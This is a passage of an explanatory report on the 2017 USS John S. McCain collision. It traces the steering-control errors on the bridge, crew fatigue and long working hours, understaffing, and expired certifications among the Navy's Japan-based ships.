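| 5:21:00 | The helmsman tells the officer of the deck that he has lost steering; the Alnic is 582 yards away |
| 5:21:55 | The first sailor reaches after steering |
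| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right shaft, but the throttles remain separate |
| 5:22:07 | The lee helmsman slows the left shaft only |
| 5:22:45 | The second-in-command notices that the ship is not slowing as expected |
| 5:23:01 | After steering takes the steering |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes it back |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles |
| 5:23:27 | After steering takes the steering again |
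| 5:23:44 | Right rudder almost stops the turn |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide |

Nobody has established who transferred the steering. According to Soule, the boatswain's mate of the watch and the lee helmsman both told investigators they were transferring thrust. The NTSB thought someone at the lee helm had probably taken the steering, which backup manual mode allowed.

The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to keep the ship straight against the current. When the rudders returned to centre, the ship began to drift left and his wheel had no effect. The console screens showed which station had control of the steering, so the crew could have found the problem by looking at them. The Navy faulted the senior officers on the bridge for not questioning the helmsman's report.

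They had some reason to believe him. The control system had crashed several times, and by March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable", as Miller and colleagues reported. Technicians were waiting in Singapore to check it.

### The override button

The ship's emergency procedure for lost steering began with pressing the red override button at the helm. The NTSB concluded that pressing it immediately would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*.

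The helmsman did not press the button because he thought it would transfer steering to after steering, at the other end of the ship. It actually transferred steering to the station where it was pressed. The Second Circuit noted that the captain had the same misconception. Pressing the button at 5:21 would have seemed dangerous to anyone who believed this, because nobody was in after steering yet. The ship did not have a complete list of who should go there in an emergency.

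The officer of the deck, by contrast, skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode, which the button would have selected. It had been in that mode until moments before, but according to the Navy's timeline, the lee helm took the steering in a computer-assisted mode. The accidental transfer therefore seems to have changed the mode as well as the station.

Instead, the crew switched to the standby steering units. This took about 15 seconds and achieved nothing, since the machinery was not at fault.

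Pressing the button in the first minute could have ended the emergency. Sailors did press it later, but by the third minute this was adding to the confusion. The court found that people on the bridge and in after steering each pressed it, thinking that this would send control aft, and so took the steering from one another. That fits the rapid exchanges after 5:23. The Navy's timeline calls the last of these the fifth transfer, although it lists only four.

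### One propeller slows

At 5:22:05 the captain ordered the speed reduced to 10 knots, which would have been sensible if both propellers had slowed. But the lee helmsman did not know that the transfer had separated the two throttles, and he slowed only the left propeller, from 87 revolutions a minute to 44. The right propeller kept turning at its old speed and pushed the bow further left.

The U.S. Navy's recorded headings show that the mismatched propellers made the ship turn faster. It turned about 14 degrees, from 230 to 216, in the first minute and a half after losing the steering. It turned another 33 degrees in the 77 seconds when the propellers were mismatched, and the rate of turn roughly doubled.

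The Navy's accounts differ on why the right shaft did not slow. The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review and the court both state that the helm still controlled it, but in the Navy's timeline, the lee helm took control of it one second before the captain's order. If the timeline is right, the lee helmsman could have slowed both shafts from his station.

The second-in-command came closest to catching the mistake. Forty seconds after the order to slow, he noticed that the ship was still going too fast and told the captain. The captain ordered 5 knots, and the lee helmsman again slowed only the left shaft. If anyone had asked why the first order had not worked, the question would have directed attention to the propeller displays. The NTSB found that nobody on the bridge was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

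### The last minute

At 5:23:00 the conning officer ordered right rudder, which would have turned the ship away from the Alnic. Over the next 27 seconds, steering control shifted to after steering, back to the helm, and then to after steering again. The sailor there did not check the rudder position before taking over, and his console held an order for 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudders moved the wrong way for several seconds.

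The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the crew could still have avoided the collision about half a minute before it happened. Some people on the bridge did not know a collision was coming until it occurred. The ship finally responded to 15 degrees of right rudder 14 seconds before impact.

The McCain's crew had given some warning. They switched on the two red lights that mean a ship cannot manoeuvre, and microphones on the Alnic picked up the destroyer's loudspeaker announcing the loss of steering. But they did not call the tanker by radio, which the captain's standing orders required, or sound the danger signal. The McCain was not broadcasting its position either.

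The Alnic's bow struck the left side of the McCain near the stern and crushed a sleeping compartment from 15 feet wide to 5. The compartment, where the ten sailors died, probably flooded completely in less than a minute. Debris covered the escape hatch. One of the compartment's two survivors swam out through the wreckage, stopping twice for air, and credited the blindfolded escape drill he had done when he joined the ship.

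Singapore's investigators reached much the same explanation. They attributed the sudden turn to "a series of missteps" at the controls, as Marine Link reported.

### Who was at the controls

Three of the watchstanders were on loan from USS Antietam, the cruiser that had damaged its propellers in Tokyo Bay in January. Antietam was under repair, and its sailors needed time at sea to earn their qualifications. Antietam's steering controls differed significantly from the McCain's.

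| Post | Experience before the collision |
|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | Qualified three weeks earlier |
| Junior officer of the deck | On loan from Antietam; recorded as qualified on the day of arrival |
| Conning officer | Commissioned in June 2017; stood a first watch in the post six weeks earlier; had not taken the basic officer course |
| Boatswain's mate of the watch | On loan from Antietam since 21 May; recorded as qualified on the day of arrival |
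| Helmsman | Enlisted in February 2017; qualified seven weeks earlier |
| Lee helmsman | On loan from Antietam since 26 May; qualified eight weeks earlier |

The captain had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification, dated five days before the McCain left Yokosuka, although the sailor had never used the ship's bridge equipment at sea. Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* reported that several of the borrowed sailors had never officially qualified on that equipment. According to the Comprehensive Review's more precise account, the ship's records listed these sailors as qualified, but the two whose qualifications had same-day dates had done nothing to requalify on the new controls.

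The use of borrowed sailors is directly relevant to the first error, because both people who tried to transfer the thrust came from Antietam. But the McCain's own crew did not understand the system either. The helmsman and the captain were wrong about the override button, and the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. The ship's checklist for qualifying helmsmen and lee helmsmen did not require them to show that they could do it, so a sailor from the McCain could have passed every requirement and still made the same mistake.

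The loan also does not prove that the McCain was short of people. The Navy said it was meant to give Antietam's sailors experience, and did not report who would have stood those watches without them. However, the Navy found that the McCain's leaders had assigned too few experienced officers to the approach to Singapore.

### The team that was due at six

The second-in-command and the navigator had recommended stationing the sea and anchor detail, a stronger team, at 5:00, when the ship was due to enter the shipping lanes. The captain chose 6:00 to let the crew rest and to reduce the risk of someone falling overboard in the dark. To compensate, he planned to stay on the bridge for the whole passage.

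The ship entered the channel at 5:20. The larger team would have put a master helmsman at the helm and a qualified engineering sailor at the lee helm, so the captain would not have needed to split the controls in traffic. The Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had called up the team in good time. That is plausible because splitting the controls started the emergency, even if the more experienced sailors also had gaps in their knowledge of the console.

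Another weakness of the captain's plan was that all the key watchstanders would have had to hand over at 6:00, inside the shipping lanes and half an hour before the harbour pilot was due aboard. Some were already changing places at 5:20 to relieve one another for meals. Neither the officer of the deck nor the conning officer had attended the previous afternoon's briefing on the passage.

The delay probably gave many sailors an extra hour of rest at most, because the ship sounded its wake-up call at 5:00. The best-qualified people also had other work to do, so the captain had to choose between rest and experience. A larger crew might have made that choice easier, but so might an earlier bedtime or a later arrival.

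### How little they had slept

The 14 watchstanders on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24 hours, and the lee helmsman had not slept the night before, according to NTSB figures in Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* noted that the average included the captain and his second-in-command. The captain had gone to his cabin at 5:30 p.m. and returned to the bridge at 1:15 a.m., so he had the chance of a night's sleep. Others had slept much less than the average.

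The ship used a rotating watch schedule, so its sailors slept at different times each day. The collision happened between 2 and 6 a.m., when the body is least alert. The NTSB found that the watchstanders, especially the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued, and that this impaired their grasp of the situation and their response to the apparent loss of steering.

It is harder to say which mistakes a rested crew would have avoided. The helmsman did not know what the override button did, and the lee helmsman had no written procedure for linking the throttles. More sleep would not have fixed either problem. Fatigue better explains what people failed to notice, such as the mismatched propellers or the reason the ship was not slowing.

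### The tanker's short-handed bridge

The Alnic was short-handed too. Its managers' safety rules required five people on the bridge in the Singapore Strait, including a dedicated lookout and an officer whose only job was to avoid collisions. It had three, and one was both lookout and helmsman. The rules also required manual steering, but the ship was on autopilot. The Second Circuit connected the use of autopilot to the short-handed bridge, because the sailor who should have been steering was keeping the lookout. Three months earlier, the managers' own inspector had watched the Alnic pass through the strait with too few people. He reported his concerns about the ship, and the company took no action. After the collision, the crew falsely added a lookout to the log.

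The NTSB nevertheless concluded that more people on the tanker's bridge would probably not have changed the outcome. In its view, the Alnic's captain could not reasonably have recognized the emergency in time to avoid the McCain. The tanker needed seven minutes and 1.35 nautical miles to stop from full speed.

The court judged the Alnic's crew more harshly, noting that the ship's radar sounded a collision alarm 75 seconds before impact and that the crew silenced it and kept the same course and speed. The Alnic's captain reduced engine power only 14 seconds before the collision and did not order the engine stopped until 42 seconds after it. The autopilot then steered the Alnic back toward its course, which swept the bow sideways through more of the McCain's hull.

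The court upheld a ruling that assigned 80 percent of the fault to the United States and 20 percent to the tanker's owner, Energetic Tank, which owed the government about $36.6 million before interest. The owner has since satisfied the judgment, according to TradeWinds. The ruling does not directly contradict the NTSB, because a crew can be at fault for not trying to avoid a collision, and for making the damage worse, even if it had little chance of preventing the impact. Energetic Tank's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) quotes the trial judge's finding that the Navy made a collision "either inevitable, or all-but inevitable".

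### Where the NTSB placed the cause

The NTSB said the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed three contributing factors: the bridge team's loss of situational awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode. The board included fatigue in its findings but not in its statement of cause. It also faulted the touchscreen design and found that the captain had increased the risk by changing the controls close to other ships. The board did not mention the size of the McCain's crew in any of its 27 findings.

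The Navy had blamed the ship more directly. Its summary, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It also acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his second-in-command, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure.

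That last point supports the NTSB's explanation. Carelessness might explain why one sailor didn't understand the controls, but not why both a recruit of six months and the ship's commander didn't. The Navy had installed the system, approved the manuals and set the basic qualification standards. However, the captain himself decided when to bring in the larger team, against his officers' advice.

The board recommended that the Navy require helmsmen, lee helmsmen and boatswain's mates of the watch to show that they can transfer steering and thrust between all the bridge stations. It also asked the Navy to adopt the rest standards of the international code for merchant crews and apply them to everyone aboard its ships.

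## How long did sailors work, and how little did they sleep?

In an internal Navy study in 2014, three years before the collisions, sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, although the Navy's plans assumed 81. John Pendleton, a GAO director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about the study a month after the McCain collision. According to his *Navy Readiness* (2017), the study included a warning that sailors who gave up sleep to finish their work could encourage a poor safety culture. The Navy nevertheless continued to base crew sizes on the 81-hour workweek.

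### Where the 108 hours went

The first two columns of figures below compare the planned week with the results of the 2014 study. The last column gives the departures from the plan, as reported in the U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review.

| Activity | Planned hours | 2014 study | Comprehensive Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive work, including watches | 70 | 90 | Watches up 29 percent |
| Training | 7 | 11 | Up 58 percent |
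| Inspections, sick call, ceremonies and administration | 4 | 7 | Up 64 percent |
| **Total on duty** | **81** | **108** | |
| Sleep | 56 | 40 | Down 28 percent |
| Meals | 14 | 9 | Down 37 percent |
| Personal and free time | 17 | 10 | Down 51 percent |

The percentages closely match the 2014 hours except for free time, so the reviewers were probably citing the same data. The percentages should not count as a second measurement.

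Forty hours of sleep a week is about 5.7 hours a night. A sailor who shares a post with two others stands 56 hours of watch a week. A 29 percent increase in watchstanding would raise that to about 72 hours, the equivalent of staffing the post with 2.3 people instead of the planned three.

In surveys of the 22 ships based in Japan, exhaustion, stress and lack of sleep were recurring complaints on 21. The reviewers also found fatigue, or poor management of rest, in all four of the 2017 accidents.

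### The Navy Secretary's objection

In December 2017, Navy Secretary Richard Spencer told reporters that the 100-hour week came from a self-reporting study with "very little science to it". He also thought the study had counted meals as work. But *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (Seck, 2017) describes a chart of the results that lists nine hours of eating separately from the 108 hours of work, which consist of 90 hours of productive work, 11 of training and 7 of administration. Even if the 108 hours had included meals, removing them would have left 99.

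His complaint about self-reporting is harder to dismiss. Pendleton's testimony does not include the number of ships or sailors in the study, or how the Navy recorded the sailors' hours. Tired people may overestimate how long they worked, and sailors who want a bigger crew have a reason to exaggerate their hours.

Fletcher compares five earlier studies of the same question that used better-documented methods. Four came from the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university. Sailors in those studies recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks and wore wrist monitors that tracked movement, so researchers could check when they were asleep, although on USS Jason Dunham only some participants wore the monitors. For the fifth study, researchers from the Center for Naval Analyses interviewed sailors on a destroyer about their previous 24 hours.

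| Ship | Setting | Sailors | Average hours on duty per week | Share above 81 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A destroyer (2001) | Indian Ocean | 67 | 84.4 | Not reported |
| USS Chung-Hoon, destroyer (2007) | Training before deployment | 21 | 92.8 | 86 percent |
| USS Port Royal and USS Lake Erie, cruisers (2009) | Exercise in the Pacific | 33 | 90.9 | 85 percent |
| USS Rentz, frigate (2009) | Training before deployment | 21 | 87.7 | 61 percent |
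| USS Jason Dunham, destroyer (2012) | Arabian Gulf | 72 | 85.6 | 63 percent |

The average of the five results is 88.3 hours. All five are above the planned 81 hours and well below 108. But the busiest sailor in each of the School's studies logged between 118 and 130 hours. The samples are small, and the monitors could verify sleep but not work. Still, the agreement among the studies suggests that a typical sailor exceeded the plan by three to twelve hours a week, compared with 27 in the 2014 study. In August 2017, John Cordle, a retired Navy captain who writes about fatigue at sea, similarly estimated that most sailors often worked 80 to 90 hours or more.

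The sleep data also point to a problem, but its size is uncertain. Green's *A comparative analysis between the Navy Standard Workweek and the actual work/rest patterns* found that sailors on the Rentz slept about nine hours a week less than planned. That works out to about 6.7 hours a night, an hour more than in the 2014 study. A later Navy average for the whole surface force, reported by HSToday, was lower than either, at 5.25 hours a day.

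Spencer was wrong about the meals but had reason to doubt that 108 hours was typical. Even so, the planning figure was too low by every one of these measurements. He called for a rigorous time study, and the Navy finished one in November 2018. It then revised the standard workweek, according to a later update to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017). At the end of 2018, sailors were still telling GAO that they worked 100-hour weeks, according to Navy Times' *Navy improving 7th Fleet but sailors work 100 hour weeks lack sleep* (2018).

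The international convention for merchant crews that Fletcher cites lets a ship either limit work to 72 hours a week or guarantee at least 77 hours of rest, which leaves up to 91 for work. Navy warships are exempt, but the Navy's planned week would break the 72-hour limit and meet the 91-hour one. The 88-hour average also breaks the lower limit and is only three hours under the higher one. A 108-hour week exceeds the higher limit by 17 hours.

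### What lost sleep does to a watchstander

A watchstander may have to watch an unchanging sea for hours and then react quickly. Lack of sleep impairs both abilities. In a 2003 experiment by Belenky and colleagues, which Fletcher describes, researchers restricted people's sleep for seven days and tested how fast they responded to a signal. Those limited to between three and five hours a night came to respond much more slowly, and after three days of recovery they still had not returned to their original speed. The watchstanders on the McCain's bridge averaged 4.9 hours of sleep the night before the collision, which is within that range, but they had not necessarily slept that little for a week.

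Dawson and Reid found in 1997 that staying awake for long periods slowed people's reactions in much the same way as drinking alcohol. The Fitzgerald's three watch officers had got up about 20 hours before the collision. In a driving study by Desmond and Matthews, also from 1997, fatigue impaired people's responses most when the task was least demanding. A night watch with little traffic also demands little of sailors until another ship appears.

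The effect on judgement is harder to measure. Fletcher describes an experiment in which Norwegian military students, after five days with little sleep, repeated an attack exercise they had practised on human-shaped targets. This time real people replaced the targets, and they began to move and stand up when the attack started. The students' weapons contained no live ammunition, but the students had not been told that the exercise had changed. Fifty-nine percent fired. Of those, 42 percent had noticed that something was different. The students who held their fire did not warn the others.

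Fletcher acknowledges that military obedience may explain some of the shooting. The silence of those who held back is more relevant to a ship's bridge, where safety depends on people speaking up when they see something wrong.

Tired people are also poor judges of their own condition. The Comprehensive Review found that sailors believed motivation and caffeine could make up for lost sleep. It cited research in which performance fell by up to 30 percent after one night without sleep, and by up to 60 percent during a second night of continuous mental work. A survey of US service members in Afghanistan found that those who had three or more energy drinks a day were more likely to fall asleep on watch. They were also more likely to sleep less than four hours, so the drinks may have been partly a response to exhaustion.

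Still, fatigue is not the usual cause of accidents at sea. Coast Guard researchers who examined 279 incidents in 1996 judged that fatigue had contributed to 16 percent of the serious vessel accidents and 33 percent of the injuries.

### Watches that move around the clock

How much sailors sleep depends on when their hours off fall, as well as how many they get. Many ships used a rotation called "five and dime", with five hours on watch and ten off. The cycle repeats every 15 hours, so the watch falls at a different time each day. A sailor on watch from 7 a.m. to noon is due back at 10 p.m., and most of the ten hours off fall during the working day, when the sailor has maintenance, training or paperwork to do. A sailor who got up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 21 hours when the second watch ends at 3 a.m. Cordle estimated that the rotation could give a watch officer a 20-hour day every three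 days, according to a press article reposted on Seenthis.

The Navy's traditional four-hour watches also rotate, which keeps changing when sailors can sleep. The body's clock cannot adjust that quickly, so they go to bed when they are alert and stand watch when they are sleepy.

A fixed schedule gives each sailor the same watches every day. With four hours on and eight off, for example, one section always stands watch from midnight to 4 a.m. and from noon to 4 p.m. Those hours are unpleasant, but its sailors can go to bed at the same time each day and adapt.

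Researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School compared several watch schedules aboard the Jason Dunham in 2012, during the same study that measured the crew's working hours. The trial had 122 participants, including officers. Fletcher cites it and studies by Osborn (2004) and Roberts (2012) as evidence that schedules that change daily reduce sleep and effectiveness. She does not report how much more the sailors on fixed schedules slept.

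The surface force's commanders recommended fixed schedules in messages to ships in 2013, 2016 and May 2017, but did not require them until November 2017, after both collisions. Until then, ships generally stayed on rotating schedules, as the McCain did.

USS Lake Champlain had adopted a fixed schedule before it collided with the fishing vessel in May 2017, but the Comprehensive Review found that the ship's daily routine did not support it. A sailor who comes off watch at 4 a.m. needs to sleep through the morning. If the ship holds musters, cleaning and drills then, the sailor must miss them or get up. The review made the same criticism of a schedule of 12 hours on and 12 off, which is regular but leaves no room for the administrative work that many sailors do after their watch.

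A fixed schedule works only if the captain reschedules meals, meetings and training and keeps the sleeping compartments quiet during the day. Even then, Fletcher points out, work will spread into the time set aside for sleep if sailors have more than they can finish in their waking hours. In her survey of 53 volunteers on two destroyers, 34 disagreed that sailors got adequate sleep and nine agreed. One volunteer wrote that noise and training interrupted sleep even when the schedule allowed time for it.

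The reviewers recommended three rotations that allow eight hours of unbroken sleep: four hours on and eight off, three on and nine off, and six on and 18 off. The first requires three people to cover a post. The other two leave watchstanders more time to rest but require four people, so a short-handed ship may be unable to use them.

### What a missing sailor adds to everyone else's week

If a ship has fewer people and the same work, the rest of the crew must do more or leave some of it undone. Fletcher calculated the extra hours for a destroyer with 280 funded enlisted positions. She assumed that each missing sailor would have done 70 hours of productive work a week and that the others shared it equally:

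extra hours per sailor = 70 × sailors missing ÷ sailors present

| Sailors missing | Sailors present | Extra hours per sailor per week | Extra hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 267 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 252 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 38 | 242 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 53 | 227 | 16.3 | 2.3 |

With 28 people missing, a tenth of the funded crew, a planned 81-hour week becomes almost 89 hours. That is close to the average in the five studies, although none of them tested whether vacancies caused the long hours.

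The extra work does not spread evenly across the crew, because only qualified people can stand a given watch. Suppose three sailors share a post and one leaves. The other two now each stand 84 hours of watch a week instead of 56. If they keep all their other duties, their working week grows from 81 hours to 109, while a cook on the same ship may notice no change. The Comprehensive Review reported shortages of 15 to 20 percent in some enlisted specialties on some types of ship. If the remaining sailors in a specialty share the missing work, a gap of that size adds 12 to 18 hours to a 70-hour working week.

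Captains can limit fatigue by training spare watchstanders. In Navy Times' *No rest for the weary* (2017), one former captain said he always had understudies learning the next post up. But understudies need time to learn and someone to teach them, and both are scarce on a short-handed ship.

Between May and October 2017, the Navy also filled gaps on Japan-based ships that were about to deploy by borrowing 49 sailors from ships under maintenance. The borrowed sailors lost time in port that they could have used for rest or training, and their own crews had fewer people to share the daily work.

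The evidence that vacancies lengthen working hours is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. In the 2001 destroyer study, the researchers found no relationship between a department's staffing level and the hours its people worked. Fletcher suspects that short-staffed departments got less done. Her survey gives this some support, since 27 of the 53 respondents agreed that "good enough" was a typical attitude to maintenance and 14 disagreed. If she is right, researchers who count only hours will miss some of the harm done by small crews, because it appears later as neglected equipment.

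The Comprehensive Review recommended testing the question directly by adding sailors to one ship and comparing it with another. *How Increased Manning Affects Crewmembers' Workload Inport and Underway* (Garbacz, 2019) reports the result for two older destroyers in the basic phase, the training period before a deployment. The ships' staffing differed in only one of the data collection periods, when sailors on the better-staffed ship reported working 0.8 hours less per day, or 5.6 hours less over seven days. By Fletcher's formula, a shortage of about 21 sailors would have that effect. The result fits the theory, but with only one comparison of two ships, other differences between them could explain it.

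The same study casts doubt on accounts of 100-hour weeks in port. Sailors in port reported working 48.0 hours a week, close to the 46.6 hours the Navy proposed to use for planning. The proposal also assumed 7.4 hours of leave and special time off, but the sailors reported none. Ships based in Japan may have been busier, since their schedules had no dedicated training phase like the one Garbacz studied.

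A ship could have every position filled and still have too few sailors for its work. Fletcher found that the Navy's workload model omitted many jobs that sailors had to do at sea, especially training and qualification. The model provided six sailors to help in a destroyer's kitchens and dining areas, while the ratios in the Navy's own manual called for 13. It also assumed that crews could postpone most half-yearly and yearly maintenance until they reached port. Using a fleet maintenance officer's rough estimate that crews did 30 percent of this work at sea, Fletcher calculated that a destroyer of the Fitzgerald's and McCain's type needed about 16 more people to do it.

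## How did ships keep sailing without meeting the Navy's own standards?

Overworked crews also had to find time to train. The Navy requires the crew of each cruiser and destroyer to prove its skills in about 22 areas, from navigation to anti-submarine warfare, and to prove them again when a certification expires. By June 2017, more than a third of the certifications for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired, but the ships kept sailing, as the Navy's rules allowed.

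### A schedule with no time for training

Teams of experienced senior sailors, called Afloat Training Groups, run the certifications. According to the U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review, they check a ship's equipment, go over basic skills with the crew, give hands-on training and then hold a formal test. To certify in seamanship, for example, a crew must moor the ship to a buoy and practise recovering someone who has fallen overboard.

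A ship based in the United States follows a 36-month cycle. It goes into maintenance, trains alone, trains with other ships, deploys, and then stands by in case the Navy needs it again. All its certifications lapse when maintenance starts, so the crew must earn them again in each cycle. Ships based in Japan had a 24-month cycle, and whenever they were out of major maintenance the Navy treated them as ready for missions. Their crews were supposed to fit training and certification between operations. Pendleton gave the Senate these planned shares of a cruiser's or destroyer's time:

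| Planned use of time | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18 percent | 33 percent |
| Training | 26 percent | 0 percent |
| Deployment | 19 percent | 67 percent |
| Standing by, ready to deploy | 36 percent | 0 percent |

Navy personnel called the arrangement for ships based in Japan "train on the margins". It made the ships look efficient. Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second-ranking officer, told two House subcommittees on 7 September 2017 that ships based abroad gave the Navy four times the presence of ships based at home. Pendleton, also testifying, cautioned that this was mainly because of how the Navy deployed them. The planned schedules are consistent with that explanation, since a ship based in Japan was scheduled to spend 3.5 times as large a share of its time deployed as one based at home, with the extra time taken from the training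 phase and the months on standby.

### Why demand broke the schedule

From 2015 the Navy needed more ships in the western Pacific for ballistic missile defence, exercises and a visible presence. US Pacific Command listed more than 20 joint exercises a year, and the Pacific Fleet listed nearly 150 of its own. The cruisers and destroyers of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the region, averaged 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016, an increase of 40 percent.

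The reviewers found that requests came from several sources and that nobody ranked them, so "every task was a priority". The Seventh Fleet had planned its ships' work at regular scheduling conferences, but it held none after November 2016 and relied increasingly on short-notice orders. A crew could no longer count on a free week to complete a certification. The Navy cancelled 84 training events for Japan-based ships because of operations.

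Repairs also took up time. The average Japan-based cruiser was 28 years old and the average destroyer 21. Since 2012 the Yokosuka repair facility's workload had grown by more than 15 percent but its capacity by only 10 percent, so ships came out of the yard late. The Navy leaves some repairs until a ship returns to the United States, usually after seven to ten years, but Representative Robert Wittman pointed out that the McCain had been based in Japan for more than 20 years. The fleet also rescheduled, cancelled or shortened ten of 18 smaller maintenance periods in fiscal year 2016 and six of 16 the next year because of operations.

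Even when a ship had a free week, the assessors might not be available. Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall, the Navy's director of surface warfare, told the subcommittees that the training groups in Japan had grown from 120 positions to 180, but were 30 to 40 people short because the Navy sent senior specialists to ships first. The assessors they did have were traveling from place to place to reach ships.

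An underlying cause was that the fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, while the Navy kept about 100 deployed throughout. The military has a process for moving ships to a region that is short of them, but the reviewers found that the Navy generally did not request or assign extra ships for the western Pacific.

### What happened when a certification expired

Suppose that a destroyer's certification in surface warfare, the skills for fighting other ships, runs out in March.

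1. **The test is cancelled.** The crew was due to take it in February, but the fleet sends the ship on a missile-defence patrol.
2. **The captain writes a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan.** It should explain what prevented the certification, what could go wrong without it, how the ship will reduce the danger (with extra supervision or borrowed specialists, for example) and when the crew will certify.
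3. **Headquarters accepts the plan.** The captain's superiors are supposed to check that the precautions are adequate before deciding how to use the ship.
4. **The ship sails.** If another mission takes the new test date, the captain reschedules the test again.

The Navy intended lapses in certification to be rare. By the time of the Comprehensive Review, nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one, with a plan to cover it. Almost all the plans for the Yokosuka ships listed too little training time as the cause and a later training date as the remedy. Setting a later date did nothing to make a ship safer in the meantime, so the plans had become a way to record missing certifications.

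Boxall gave the subcommittees the example of a crew that had completed every part of the seamanship certification except mooring to a buoy, because it had no chance to do so. If the next mission involved no buoys, the commander could reasonably let the ship go. Moran also said an expired certification did not necessarily mean a crew was unqualified. Both points hold for a single lapse, but the Fitzgerald had at least 14 lapses when it collided, and the reviewers found that headquarters had not recognized how the risks added up.

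The two admirals gave different answers about who approved the exceptions. Moran said the commander of the Seventh Fleet ultimately made the decision. Boxall said the commander of the surface forces, who is responsible for staffing, training and equipping ships, approved all the plans. Representative Joe Courtney told Pendleton and the admirals that he was confused about who decided. He noted that the Balisle report had recommended settling this seven years earlier.

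The reviewers found that the decision to use uncertified ships fell under the Seventh Fleet commander's authority. They also found that the Navy in Japan had not separated the job of preparing ships from that of using them. The same command was under pressure to fill missions and judged whether ships were ready for them.

### Two counts of the decline

Both GAO and the Navy measured the lapses, and their results look like mirror images:

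| | Comprehensive Review | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Completed certifications | Expired certifications |
| Which ships | The Navy's Japan-based force | Cruisers and destroyers based in Japan |
| Earlier figure | 93 percent (2014) | 7 percent (January 2015) |
| Later figure | 62 percent (2016) | 37 percent (June 2017) |

The two series are not directly comparable, because the Japan-based force also includes amphibious ships and minesweepers, and a certification that a crew never earned is neither completed nor expired. Subtracting GAO's figures from 100 and joining the two series would therefore not reliably show that certifications collapsed by 2016 and then held steady. Both counts show a decline of similar scale, but not precisely when it happened.

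GAO's figures covered 11 ships with 22 certifications each, so 7 percent is about 17 expired certifications and 37 percent is about 90. More than two-thirds of the expired ones had been out of date for at least five months, according to Pendleton, so most were more than brief gaps between a deadline and a test.

Eight of the 11 ships had no current certification in seamanship, but Boxall explained that the test mostly covers work on deck, such as tying up the ship and handling boats. The McCain's seamanship certification had not expired, and both the McCain and the Fitzgerald were certified in navigation, the area that seems most relevant to the collisions.

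The navigation certification was a weak test. A crew could earn it without showing that it could avoid other ships, use radar effectively or deal with equipment failures on the bridge. The assessors used checklists and did not grade how well the bridge and the combat information center worked together. When they examined the Fitzgerald in February 2017, four months before its collision, their comments on most of the exercises noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations. They did not mention the pattern in their summary, and the ship held its certification.

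The Navy's simulators had similar gaps. They had no place for the combat information center's team and could not reproduce the fleet's different ship control systems. The Comprehensive Review concluded that crews had no rigorous training for a real or perceived loss of steering, the emergency the McCain's crew faced.

The surface warfare certification came closer to testing the right skills, because its harder exercises required some cooperation between the bridge and the center. It had expired on both destroyers. The reviewers found that it was between nine and 17 months out of date on the ships in the 2017 accidents. Renewing it might have exposed the Fitzgerald's divided watch team, but the assessors would not have graded teamwork directly in this certification either.

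The number of expired certifications is a poor measure of how dangerous a ship was, because some lapses were harmless and some current certifications gave false assurance. The count is better evidence of how little time crews had to train.

### A lower target for staffing

The Navy also relaxed its staffing target for these ships. Ships based in Japan had been supposed to have 95 percent fill (positions with someone in them) and 95 percent fit (positions held by someone of the right skill and rank). Ships based in Spain or deploying from the United States had targets of 90 percent for both. When the Navy put more sailors on ships between 2014 and 2016, after several years of decline, it set a common target of 95 percent fill and 92 percent fit.

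This meant a destroyer in Japan could have seven or eight more sailors of the wrong seniority for their jobs, while the total number aboard stayed the same. The change was small, and it let the Navy raise the targets for other ships. But it treated all deploying ships alike, even though only those from the United States had a training phase to bring inexperienced sailors up to standard. It was also hard to reconcile with the Navy's own readiness manual, which Pendleton cited. According to the manual, ships based overseas should maintain the highest levels of training and staffing because they must always be ready.

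The 2002 change in planning figures had made shortages harder to see, but in 2016 staffing on deploying ships began to fall below even the new target. The Comprehensive Review attributed this partly to underfunded personnel costs and fewer recruits that year. Rules on tour length and on who could serve abroad made staffing even harder for ships overseas.

The Navy covered the most urgent gaps by lending sailors from ships under repair. In 2017, many of the ships that borrowed sailors could not otherwise have met the requirements to deploy. Like a mitigation plan, a loan let a ship leave on time without fixing the underlying shortage, although a loan did put a person in the job. No formal policy ensured that borrowed sailors were qualified on their new ship's equipment, and those on the McCain were not.

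### The warnings and the answers

In May 2015, GAO had warned about the Japan-based ships and recommended that the Navy give them a sustainable schedule and assess the long-term risks of basing ships overseas. The Department of Defense largely agreed, but replied that the Navy was already "well aware" of the risks and had accepted them to provide the presence that regional commanders wanted. Pendleton read that reply aloud to the House subcommittees and said that, in retrospect, accepting the risks was a bad gamble.

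The department also reported in 2015 that it had drawn up new schedules. In August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials told GAO that the schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review. The Navy had not completed the risk assessment either, and it planned to base another destroyer at Yokosuka in 2018.

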